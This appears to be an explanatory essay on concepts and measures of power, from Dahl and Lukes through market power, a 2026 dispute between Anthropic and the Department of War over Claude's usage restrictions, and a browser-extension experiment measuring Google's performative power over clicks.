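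Lukes suggested looking at what people do when control over them weakens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they see a chance to escape a low position. In India, members of lower castes often took up vegetarianism, gave up alcohol and adopted Brahmin rituals to raise their caste's rank, although in theory this was forbidden. They evidently did not regard their position as fixed, even though outsiders have often thought the caste system rested on genuine consensus. But people who climb a hierarchy may still accept it. Lukes found stronger evidence in the mass conversions of Untouchables to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. He admitted that such evidence is never conclusive. One reason is that a new religion or government may also shape what people want.

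Raymond Wolfinger, another political scientist, raised a related problem. Suppose a theory predicts that people left to themselves would demand equality, but they do not. Either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing at random who receives a message, as they do in experiments on AI persuasion, but they cannot randomly assign people to spend their lives in different societies. The objection therefore does not refute the definition, but it makes the definition very hard to apply to beliefs people have held since childhood.

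Lukes originally also required that power work against B's interests, meaning roughly what B would choose if B could choose independently of A. In his second edition, he called this a mistake because people can also use power to advance the interests of others. Baldwin gives the examples of seat belts, teaching and parenting. He also endorses Dahl's argument that we can define power and interests separately and still say everything we want to about them. This seems right. To show that a company changed what its workers want, one needs to know what they would otherwise have wanted. Showing that the change was bad for them also requires a view of what is good for them.

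### The master who never interferes

Lukes also came to think that he had confused power with its exercise, a confusion the philosopher Peter Morriss criticised in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*. Lukes points out that Dahl's article is ambiguous on this point, since it first describes power as what A *can* get B to do and a little later as a successful attempt to get B to do it.

Republican political philosophers (unrelated to the American party) think power can make people unfree even if nobody uses it. In Philip Pettit's definition, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in some of the other's choices with impunity and at will. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes for now, but only because the master allows it, so republicans say he is not free.

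Dahl's definition covers most of this case, because the master could get the slave to do almost anything. But the definition does not require the powerful party to be unaccountable. Two employers might each be able to get a worker to accept the night shift, even though one would have to justify the change to an independent tribunal and the other answers to nobody. Dahl's measure of power, M, may be the same for both, but only the second employer dominates the worker.

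M is also low when B already wants to comply, as with the keen student. If the slave has no wish to leave the estate, M is zero for an order to stay, yet he is no freer than a slave who longs to leave. Brian Barry, quoted in *Power and Luck*, proposed that an actor has more power the more opposition he could overcome, whether or not anyone opposes him now. Applying this to M means repeating the calculation for other things B might come to want. The master of the contented slave then has enormous power. Impunity still has to be recorded separately.

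Whether that extra information matters depends on why someone is asking about power. *Nobody to Shoot* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012) reports that Morriss identified three reasons for wanting a concept of power: to achieve practical aims, to assign moral responsibility and to evaluate societies. Barry's example of a practical aim was that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. For that purpose, it is more useful to know what an official can get others to do than whether a court can review it. Someone judging how free a society is needs to know both.

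*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the republican idea to AI, mainly to the algorithms behind social media and online advertising. In one example, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser because targeted advertisements on other devices could spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid interference, so this is also a case of anticipated reactions. A more serious example is TikTok, where American lawmakers feared that China could promote or hide content. Hamilton argues that users could not hold its Chinese owner to account.

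Hamilton argues that people can't fully escape this domination by deleting their accounts, because avoiding all such systems would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet, even at work, and people who leave must still live under politicians elected by those who stay. Companies have begun to give users some control, for instance by letting them refuse tracking across apps, and Hamilton counts this as a modest reduction in domination.

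Hamilton concedes that recent research has dispelled some fears about social media algorithms radicalising people, but maintains that the potential to influence society is enough to make people less free. This conclusion is too quick, because it holds only if the potential exists. If a company could barely change its users' opinions even by trying, it would have little power over them to abuse. However, studies of what an algorithm does today may not show what its owner could do by redesigning it.

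Dahl's definition can also cover cases that domination leaves out. Pettit limits unjust interference to more or less intentional attempts to worsen someone's choices. Hamilton describes a teenager who tailors her behaviour to earn a higher place in Snapchat's ranking of friends, a feature ostensibly meant only to reflect friendships. It is hard to find an intention to make her choices worse, but the company has changed what she does, which counts as power under Dahl's definition if unintended effects are included.

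### Housing markets and the people in them

Lukes identified a more awkward problem for any definition that relies on what B would otherwise have done. Suppose two companies each threaten to leave a town if the council passes a pollution law, and either threat would be enough to stop it. The council drops the law. It would have done the same if only one company had made the threat, so M is zero for each company, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither had power over the council. In such cases, known as overdetermination, the definition, read literally, gives the wrong answer even if we know all the facts. Researchers can fix this by calculating M for the two companies together, or for each as if the other had made no threat. They then have to state what they assume about everyone else, which Dahl's formula does not specify.

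This remedy helps much less when thousands of people contribute to a result. In the twentieth century many middle-class white families left older American cities for the suburbs, hoping for good services and fairly low taxes. Industry left too. City revenues shrank just as large numbers of African Americans arrived from the rural South and needed affordable homes. No single family's move made much difference, and the combined effect was largely unintended.

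Clarissa Hayward argues that students of power should include such constraints, because people created them and could change them. For example, suburbs can use zoning to keep out blocks of flats because the law lets them decide how their land is used. Even an official who votes for such zoning is under pressure from local voters, who do not include the renters it keeps out. Looking only for individuals to blame would therefore leave these arrangements in place.

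Lukes replies that power belongs to agents who could have acted otherwise, and that calling structures powerful makes it easier for officials to blame the system. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, for example, senior Pentagon officials cited constitutional limits on sending combat troops into a state. But a sheriff in Michigan ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending food, water and rescuers.

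Dahl's definition fits Lukes's view, since A has to be a person or an organisation and a housing market is neither. It therefore misses structural constraints, and anyone who used it alone to judge how free poor tenants are would overlook a good deal. Extending the word "power" to markets would help little, because it would be harder to ask who could have acted differently. It is more useful to look for the actors who can change the structure. A state legislature that could overrule suburban zoning has power over the suburbs, even if it has never tried to.

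### Powerful or lucky?

Some people get what they want without doing anything, like the senator who already agreed with the majority. Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful. Dowding described some groups as "systematically lucky", because the way society is organised regularly gives them what they want. Capitalists are his main example. Governments that want to win the next election have reasons to avoid a move to socialism, so capitalists benefit without having to intervene. Dowding distinguishes powerful groups from merely lucky ones by whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

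Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund reply in *Power and Luck* that capitalists do not need to respond politically. Businesses constrain politicians just by pursuing their normal affairs, because a government's electoral prospects depend heavily on how businesses behave. They argue that a lottery win may be luck, but that a better explanation is needed when outcomes regularly match a group's interests. They add that the Scandinavian countries, with their social democratic history, distribute income and provide welfare differently, which suggests that political choices affect how much power capitalists have.

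Lukes and Haglund raise the same objection to Dowding's account of people who lose out. Dowding argues that groups often fail to organise because of their own characteristics, and warns against assuming that someone powerful must be stopping them. Lukes and Haglund agree that power must be shown, not assumed. But American employers who illegally punish workers for trying to form a union face only mild penalties, so the workers' failure to organise may be partly the result of their employers' power.

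Dahl's comparison can settle some of these disputes, one decision at a time. Suppose a government abandons a tax on profits. If it would have kept the tax had it not expected firms to invest less, firms as a group had power over the decision, even if no executive contacted a minister. If ministers would have abandoned the tax anyway because they thought it was a bad one, the firms benefited from luck rather than power.

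Power that somebody exercised years before may help explain how the ministers came to think so. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian mining area, where miners struggled openly against mine owners but eventually acquiesced. They think that winning open conflicts can give one side control of the agenda, and that this control can in time change what the other side wants. A researcher who arrived after the miners had acquiesced would find that they asked for little that the owners opposed, and might conclude that the owners were lucky. To measure the owners' power, the researcher would have to ask what the miners would have wanted if they had not lost the earlier struggles.

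## When do buyers, sellers, employers and states have power over one another?

Dahl's definition may miss some kinds of power, but in markets it is too broad, because it counts every purchase as an exercise of power. A customer who pays $4 for a loaf gets the baker to hand over bread he would otherwise have kept, and the baker gets the customer to part with $4, so M is close to 1 in both directions. Dahl might not have minded, since he counted a bribe as influence. But a definition this broad is little help in working out which companies or governments can push others around.

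### Threats and offers

One way to narrow the definition is to ask whether A leaves B worse off for refusing. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Coercion* (1969), compared A's proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. A makes a threat if refusing would leave B worse off than in the baseline, and an offer if accepting would leave B better off and refusing would change nothing. The baker's price is an offer, because a customer who walks away still has her $4. A robber who demands $4 for sparing her life is threatening her, because nobody would have killed her in the normal course of events.

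"Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, and Nozick noted that the two can differ. In one example, an owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. In another, a dealer who normally sells drugs to an addict for $20 says that today he will supply them only if the addict beats someone up. The dealer is hardly morally obliged to supply drugs, but the addict was counting on buying them as usual. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline B prefers, which makes both proposals threats.

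The choice of baseline matters in business too. Suppose a manufacturer has bought a component from the same supplier for ten years, and the supplier now refuses to sell it unless the manufacturer also buys the supplier's software. This looks like a threat, because the manufacturer has designed its products around the component and expected to go on buying it. The same proposal would be an offer if it came from a company the manufacturer had never dealt with.

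Nozick's test classifies what A does as a threat or an offer, but does not measure A's power. The only surgeon in a remote town might ask for a patient's life savings for an urgent operation. Unless the surgeon has a duty to operate for less, this is an offer, because a patient who refuses is no worse off than if the surgeon lived elsewhere. The surgeon still has power over the patient, who will do nearly anything the surgeon asks.

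### Need and alternatives

The surgeon's power comes from the patient's dependence, which the sociologist Richard Emerson analysed in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). B depends more on A the more B wants something that A controls, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson equated A's power over B with B's dependence on A. He defined power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so his definition, like Barry's, covers demands that A has not yet made.

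An *outside option* is the best alternative open to someone who refuses or leaves a relationship. If the shop next door sells the same loaf for $4.10, the baker's customer will put up with at most about ten cents' worth of inconvenience. M is still close to 1 for the purchase, but it is zero for any demand that she would pay more than ten cents to avoid. The surgeon could impose almost any burden. We can therefore distinguish the two cases by how burdensome a demand B would accept before leaving.

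Both sides of a relationship often depend on each other, and Emerson insisted that their power does not cancel out. Two firms that would each go bankrupt without the other have a great deal of power over each other, while two strangers have none, although both relationships are balanced. When a relationship is unbalanced, the weaker side can try to want less of what the stronger side controls, or find other sources of it. It can also give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, for example by giving it status. Or it can join with others so that the stronger side has no alternative to dealing with them as a group, as workers do when they form a union.

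### What a job is worth

Many economists have thought that competition removes this kind of power, because anyone can deal with someone else. In *The Economics and Politics of Consumer Sovereignty* (1972), Abba Lerner called an economic transaction "a solved political problem". In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz compared an employer who tells a worker to type a letter with a shopper who tells a grocer which tuna to sell her. In their view, the employer and the shopper can do no more than take their business elsewhere, so the shopper can "fire" her grocer just as the employer can fire the worker.

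In *Power and Wealth in a Competitive Capitalist Economy* (1992), the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argued that A has power over B if A can further its own interests by imposing or threatening sanctions on B, while B cannot do the same to A. A worker who loses her job may lose a lot, even if hundreds of firms compete to hire people like her, whereas a grocer who loses one customer loses almost nothing.

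Their explanation starts from the fact that an employment contract can specify hours but not how hard someone works. An employer who wants effort therefore pays more than the worker could get if she lost the job, and dismisses people who slack. Let W be her weekly wage, F her weekly income if she loses the job, T the number of weeks before she finds a similar one, and p the increase in her chance of dismissal if she slacks. If e is what she would pay to avoid the extra effort, she works hard as long as

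p × T × (W − F) ≥ e

Suppose a worker earns $900 a week. If she lost her job, she would get $600 a week from benefits and odd jobs, and would need 20 weeks to find similar work, so the loss would cost her 20 × $300 = $6,000. Her manager wants her to work harder for the next three months, which she would pay $500 to avoid. Slacking would raise her chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, giving it an expected cost of $600. This is more than $500, so she works harder.

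How well the threat of dismissal works depends on her outside option. If more generous benefits raised her fallback income to $700 a week, slacking would cost her only $400 on average, and she would refuse. If she could start an identical job the next morning, dismissal would cost her nothing. With her original fallback income, the employer could cut her wage to $850 before the threat stopped working. If better monitoring meant that slacking raised her chance of dismissal by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the wage could fall as low as $725.

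Competition between employers doesn't remove the gap between a worker's wage and what she could get without the job, because a firm that closed the gap would lose its hold over its staff. When every firm pays more than people can get without a job, more people want jobs than firms will hire. This makes dismissal costly for the worker and lets the firm replace her cheaply if she leaves. The firm can therefore decide how hard she works even if it earns no more than an ordinary profit.

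Bowles and Gintis's requirement that B be unable to sanction A fits this worker well but is a poorer fit for an engineer who alone understands a company's main product, because the company and the engineer can each do the other great harm. They offered the requirement only as part of a sufficient condition, so the engineer's case is not a counterexample. For such cases, it seems better to follow Emerson and estimate power separately in each direction.

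### Prices and power

When economists say that a firm has market power, they usually mean that it can hold its price above marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The standard measure is Lerner's, from *The Concept of Monopoly and the Measurement of Monopoly Power* (1934):

L = (P − MC)/P

A firm that charges $10 for something that costs $6 to produce has a Lerner index of 0.4, and a firm in a perfectly competitive market has an index of 0. If a firm sets its price to maximise profit, the index equals one divided by the elasticity of demand. An index of 0.4 therefore means that a 1 per cent price rise would reduce the number of units the firm sells by about 2.5 per cent. The index is similar to Emerson's idea, since customers with good alternatives leave quickly when the price rises.

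The two measures can still give very different results. Suppose a small studio sells a computer game for $5, and an extra copy costs it 5 cents. Its Lerner index is 0.99, but its customers would play something else if it demanded much beyond the price. Now suppose a supplier provides a hospital's records system at cost, for $100 per user. The Lerner index is 0. But if switching would cost the hospital $2 million, the supplier could get it to accept new working practices or share its data, as long as complying cost the hospital less than that. The supplier may be keeping its price low so that more hospitals come to depend on it.

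The index does not capture the supplier's power because it measures only how much money a firm is extracting now, and the supplier could demand something other than money or make its demands later. Customers can even have some power over a firm because its index is high. A seller who makes $4 on every $10 sale loses $4 when a buyer leaves, whereas one who sells at marginal cost loses nothing. A large customer of a very profitable firm may therefore be able to demand a good deal.

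European competition law uses a different test. In *United Brands v Commission* (1978), the Court of Justice defined a dominant position as economic strength that lets a firm prevent effective competition by giving it the power to act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. The same definition underlies later cases such as *Google Shopping*. It directly concerns how little power others have over the firm, and only indirectly what the firm can get others to do.

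The facts of *United Brands* connect the two questions. The company sold Chiquita bananas to firms that ripened them for the shops. When one of these ripeners, the Danish firm Olesen, took part in an advertising campaign for the rival brand Dole, United Brands stopped supplying it. The Court held that this was an abuse, partly because such a sanction would discourage other ripeners from promoting rivals. EU law allows firms to be dominant and prohibits only the abuse of dominance. German law also restrains some firms that do not dominate a market, if other businesses depend on them and have no adequate and reasonable alternative. That provision closely resembles Emerson's account of power, and it would suit the hospital better than the Lerner index does.

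### When states threaten to stop trading

Governments can use other people's business relationships as a base of power. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023), by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models a powerful country, called a hegemon, that threatens to cut foreign firms and governments off from trade or finance. Its demands may include higher prices, import restrictions or political concessions. The target complies if meeting the demand would hurt it less than being cut off, which is the same comparison the worker made.

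The hegemon's advantage is that it can coordinate threats across unrelated industries. Imagine a foreign manufacturer that would lose $30 million without one American supplier and $50 million without its American bank. The supplier has no reason to give up a good customer to help the bank or to serve foreign policy. If the US government can threaten to cut off both unless the manufacturer meets a single demand, it can obtain a concession costing the manufacturer up to $80 million, and perhaps more if losing both at once would cost more than the two separate losses combined.

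The same economists found in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024) that such power grows disproportionately as a country gets closer to controlling the whole supply of an input. A standard model of substitution shows why. If buyers can substitute moderately well between sources (an elasticity of substitution of 3), losing a country that supplies half of an input raises the input's effective cost by 41 per cent. The increase is 124 per cent if the country supplies 80 per cent, and 216 per cent if it supplies 90 per cent. A buyer therefore gains more protection by reducing its dependence from 90 to 80 per cent than from 50 per cent to zero.

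For the same reason, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger think that countries could become much more secure by diversifying in a few key sectors. They estimate that American power rests mainly on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. But each country that withdraws from a shared system to protect itself makes the system less useful to those that remain. If every country does this separately, the world economy ends up more fragmented than any of them would have chosen.

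### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the American government used several of these threats against a domestic company, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic's customer was the Department of War, the government's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the events, which the two sides mostly did not dispute.

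American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Department told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not those two. It repeatedly offered to help the Department switch to another supplier.

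On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and others, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. The Department made the designation formal in early March. Toropin (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, called this step unprecedented.

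Anthropic sued in two courts under two procurement laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Department's exclusion of Claude under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI policy.

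ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the California ruling remained in effect. The Department may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but may not enforce the wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

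Each side had some power over the other:

| | The Department over Anthropic | Anthropic over the Department |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Its contracts, its legal authority to exclude suppliers, and other firms' wish to keep military work | A model already built into classified systems, with no replacement ready |
| Means | Threatening exclusion, a boycott and compulsion, then imposing the first two | Refusing to sign a contract without the two restrictions |
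| Scope | The terms on which Anthropic sells Claude | Two military uses of Claude |

Nozick's baseline helps separate an ordinary commercial dispute from this one. A customer who says "agree, or we'll buy elsewhere" leaves the seller roughly where it would be without a contract, and nobody in the California case disputed that the Department could choose another supplier. Telling other firms to stop dealing with Anthropic would leave the company worse off than if it had never sold to the military at all. Anthropic feared the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its agreement with the Department. The boycott would also have made Anthropic more dependent on the government by removing its other customers.

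The amount of power the Department had over Anthropic varied between terms of the contract. M is zero so far for the two remaining restrictions, because Anthropic kept them despite the ultimatum. M was probably higher for the others, since Anthropic gave most of them up after the Department asked, although it had already been willing to relax its terms for military users. Losing billions of dollars is a severe sanction, but Anthropic said that abandoning the two remaining restrictions would contradict its founding purpose. It may also have expected the courts to block the harshest measures.

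The government had much more power over other organisations. Within hours of the President's order, the agency that runs a shared AI service for the government suspended all Anthropic models, and State Department officials received instructions to cancel everything with the company. These agencies had been free to use Claude that morning and would have remained so without the order. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competing model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it. The President has authority, in Weber's sense, over agencies, while his administration's power over private firms rested more on their fear of losing business.

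Anthropic and the Department disagreed about how much power the company had over military operations. Hegseth accused it of trying to seize a "veto" over them. A Pentagon statement reported in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) also objected to a supplier inserting itself into the chain of command. Amodei replied that the company's restrictions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, later testified that its leaders had told him the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any operational control beyond its usage policy.

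Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce that policy, because it could not see the Department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model already in use. The appeals court's majority answered that the Department would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training. This reasonably describes a base of power, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic would have used it for sabotage. The two restrictions changed the Department's behaviour only if it would otherwise have used Claude for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. If it had no plans to do either, M was close to zero, however important the principle was to both sides.

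Anthropic's stronger source of power was the Department's lack of alternatives. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, but in the same meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to compel Anthropic to provide it. Even after declaring Claude a security risk, he required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (March 2026) reported that the military would need more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran. Scientific American also described how military users had spent months learning which of Claude's answers to distrust, and would now have to learn a new model's mistakes.

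These costs did not give Anthropic a lasting advantage. In September Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had already moved to other suppliers and that some users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael was a party to the dispute and had good reason to make the change sound easy. Still, the Department found other suppliers, as Emerson would have expected of a dependent customer, and within about seven months Anthropic had lost most of the power it had drawn from being the only supplier.

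The dispute may also affect what other AI companies do. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic made a similar argument in its request for a rehearing. If companies now avoid restrictions they would otherwise have insisted on, the government has gained power over them without threatening them directly. But Hegseth said in February that the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If he was right, they would have accepted his terms anyway, and the government's treatment of Anthropic mainly influences companies that might have refused later.

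*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls the dispute a "warning shot" and takes its definition of power from Weber. The Department appears more powerful by that definition than by Dahl's. It wanted advanced AI models that no supplier could restrict. It did not change Anthropic's position on the two restrictions, but it largely got what it wanted by replacing Anthropic.

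## How far can a digital platform steer its users?

The Department of War had to threaten Anthropic openly, and Anthropic could refuse. But a company that runs a search engine or a video site can change what millions of people do without demanding anything of them, because it decides what they see first. The usual measures of market power don't suit such companies well. Many charge their users nothing and earn money from advertisers, and economists often disagree about which market they are in. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) therefore proposed measuring a firm's performative power, which they defined as the largest average change in a population's behaviour that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm.

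### From one student to a whole population

In symbols, performative power is

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people who use the platform, and |U| is their number. For each person u, z(u) is what that person does under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the company switched to algorithm f. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*. The distance between them, dist, might be a difference in minutes watched or in money spent. Because people's choices vary by chance, the formula uses the expected value, E, of this distance. Adding up the expected distances and dividing by |U| gives the average for the population. F is the set of algorithms the company could adopt, and sup (supremum, which here works like a maximum) gives the largest average that any of them would produce.

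Suppose a video platform has three users and could replace its current algorithm with either of two others. The outcome is how many minutes of news each user watches per day.

| | Now | Under A | Under B | Change under A | Change under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 45 | 0 | 15 |
| Carla | 60 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 33.3 | 33.3 | 48.3 | 6.7 | 15 |

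Algorithm B has the larger average effect, so P is 15 minutes a day. Algorithm A would change Ana's and Carla's news watching by 10 minutes each in opposite directions, leaving the total unchanged. Its average effect is still 6.7 minutes, because the average counts the size of each change and ignores its direction.

P measures what the company could do with the most effective algorithm available, whereas Dahl's M measures the effect of a single act. P is also an average, so it doesn't show how the effect is spread across users. A platform that could change everyone's viewing by 15 minutes has the same P as one that could change only a tenth of its users' viewing, but by two and a half hours.

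The formula compares the same person under two algorithms, so P is a causal measure. Some recommendation systems may just be good at predicting what people were going to watch anyway. Such a system resembles Dahl's chameleon senator. If people would watch the same videos under any other algorithm, the company's performative power is zero, however accurate the system's predictions are.

The answer depends heavily on how an investigator defines U, the outcome and F. U can be the viewers or the people who make the videos, and the outcome can be anything from minutes of news to the length of a video. These two choices set the domain and scope of the power being measured. If F includes shutting the service down, nearly every popular platform has enormous power, since its users would have to do something else with their time. P is therefore a family of measures, and two platforms' scores are comparable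 only if the investigator has made the same choices for both. Because P is the largest effect the company could have, the measured effect of any single change is a lower bound on it, which makes P easier to use.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and colleagues used the concept to distinguish two ways of making good predictions. A video platform can *learn* from past data what its users tend to watch. It can also *steer* them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable, for example by recommending addictive videos or rewarding creators who keep making the same kind of video. A company that only learns treats people's behaviour as fixed. To steer them, a company has to work out how they would react to a different algorithm, often by running experiments on them.

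A company with little performative power gains little from steering. Measure its prediction error after it has introduced an algorithm and people have reacted. Then

error after learning ≤ error after the best possible steering + 4 × L_z × P

L_z is the most that the error can change when someone's behaviour changes by one unit. Under any available algorithm, people's behaviour is on average at most P away from their present behaviour, so behaviour under any two algorithms differs by at most 2P on average. The argument uses this bound twice, once for the learned algorithm and once for the best steering algorithm, which gives the 4.

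Suppose L_z is 1 and learning leaves an error of 0.20. If P is 0.005, steering could not bring the error below 0.18. If P is 0.1, the possible gain is 0.4, which is more than the whole error, so the bound rules nothing out. The result is therefore informative only about companies with little power, which Hardt and colleagues compare to firms that have to accept the market price. A small gain from steering also doesn't show that a company has little power, because it may be able to change its users' behaviour a great deal in ways that earn it nothing.

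### What users will put up with

To find out what determines P, Hardt and colleagues analysed a simple model in which people adjust something about themselves to satisfy an algorithm. Creators might change the length of their videos, for example, so that a platform will promote them. Promotion is worth γ to a creator and her outside option is worth β, so the most she will spend on adjusting is the difference, Δγ. If one platform has the market to itself, then

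P ≤ 2LΔγ

where L is the largest change in behaviour that one unit of spending can buy.

Suppose promotion is worth $100 a month to a creator who could earn $70 elsewhere, so Δγ is $30. Left to herself, she would make 20-minute videos. Each minute longer or shorter costs her $2, so L is half a minute per dollar. To win promotion, she would make videos as long as 35 minutes or as short as 5. If the platform has been rewarding 35-minute videos and switches to rewarding 5-minute ones, her videos become 30 minutes shorter, which is 2 × 0.5 × 30. The formula contains a 2 because the platform may already have pushed her as far as she will go in the other direction. Emerson's point about dependence also applies to the platform's algorithm. If her outside option improves to $90, the most the platform can change the length of her videos falls to 10 minutes. At $100 it falls to zero, even though the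 platform is still a monopoly.

A single rule seldom pushes all creators as far as they are willing to go. If the platform promotes only videos of at least 35 minutes, the creator in the example adds 15 minutes to hers. Someone who already makes 40-minute videos changes nothing, and someone who makes 5-minute videos doesn't try to reach the target. With a separate target for each creator, the platform can push all of them that far. Hardt and colleagues proved that full personalisation maximises performative power if the platform can use any rule and creators can't disguise who they are.

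Both results assume that people know the rule, choose rationally and never do more than they need to. Real creators often have to guess what an algorithm rewards, so a platform may get them to do more than the model predicts, or the wrong thing.

Competition between two platforms can be enough to reduce each one's performative power to zero. In this version of the model, each platform accepts people who score above a threshold on a single characteristic. It gains as much from accepting a good candidate as it loses from accepting a bad one. The two services are interchangeable, so people choose whichever leaves them better off after allowing for the effort of adjusting. Each platform lowers its threshold to attract people from the other, until going any lower would leave it with a net loss. If one of them then raised its threshold, nobody would adjust to it, because everyone would use the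 other platform. This is similar to Bertrand competition in economics, where two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

People in this model can always find an equally good alternative at once, unlike a worker who loses her job. Few real platforms are so easy to replace, since people who leave may lose their contacts, followers or viewing history. F excludes any rule that would lose the platform money, so the result doesn't cover a company willing to run at a loss. The result also applies only to each platform acting alone. If competing platforms colluded, they could together have as much power as a monopoly.

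### Swapping Google's results

Although only Google can change its algorithm, researchers can change how its results appear on a volunteer's screen. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension called Powermeter that does this. Each time a participant searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. It could reorder or hide results but never added any. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each participant's first four days, in case joining the study had changed their behaviour, and from pages the extension could not interpret reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99 per cent of them on Google.

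The first ordinary result received 43 per cent of the clicks under Google's own ordering. When the extension swapped it with the second, its share fell by 19 percentage points to 24 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent of its clicks. Swapping it with the third result reduced its share by 27 points. Whichever result appeared first received the most clicks, but Google's own first choice received more in that position than the others did, so participants weren't choosing by position alone.

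These differences in probability are estimates of M and lower bounds on P. A net change of 27 points would understate the total change if some people moved the other way, and Google could make much bigger changes than a swap. Its performative power over clicks on the first result was therefore at least about 0.27 for these participants.

Google also places advertisements and a box of illustrated shopping links on some pages. The extension could hide these but not add them, so the researchers estimated the effect of adding them by comparing pages with and without them. The losses for the first ordinary result were as follows.

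| Change to the page | Searches covered | Share of clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Swap with the second result | All | 44% |
| Add the shopping box | Those with a shopping box | 23% |
| Add the box and advertisements | Those with a shopping box | 44% |
| Swap and add the box | Those with a shopping box | 53% |
| Swap and add the box and advertisements | Those with a shopping box | 66% |

The 66 per cent estimate is much less reliable than the one for a simple swap. Searches with a shopping box made up only 3.2 per cent of the total, or fewer than 2,000 clicks, and these were divided among the different arrangements.

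The researchers had approached participants personally or by email, and the participants knew they were in a study. They may not be typical of Google's users. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain when a result dropped two places, so the main finding probably doesn't depend on who volunteered.

The effects of making such changes permanent are harder to predict. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept theirs small so that people would go on searching as usual. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation of Google, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. People who don't notice one swapped pair may switch to another search engine if their results become obviously bad, or learn to look further down the page. Powermeter measured how far Google could redirect clicks before users had time to react like this.

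### A third of a website's visitors?

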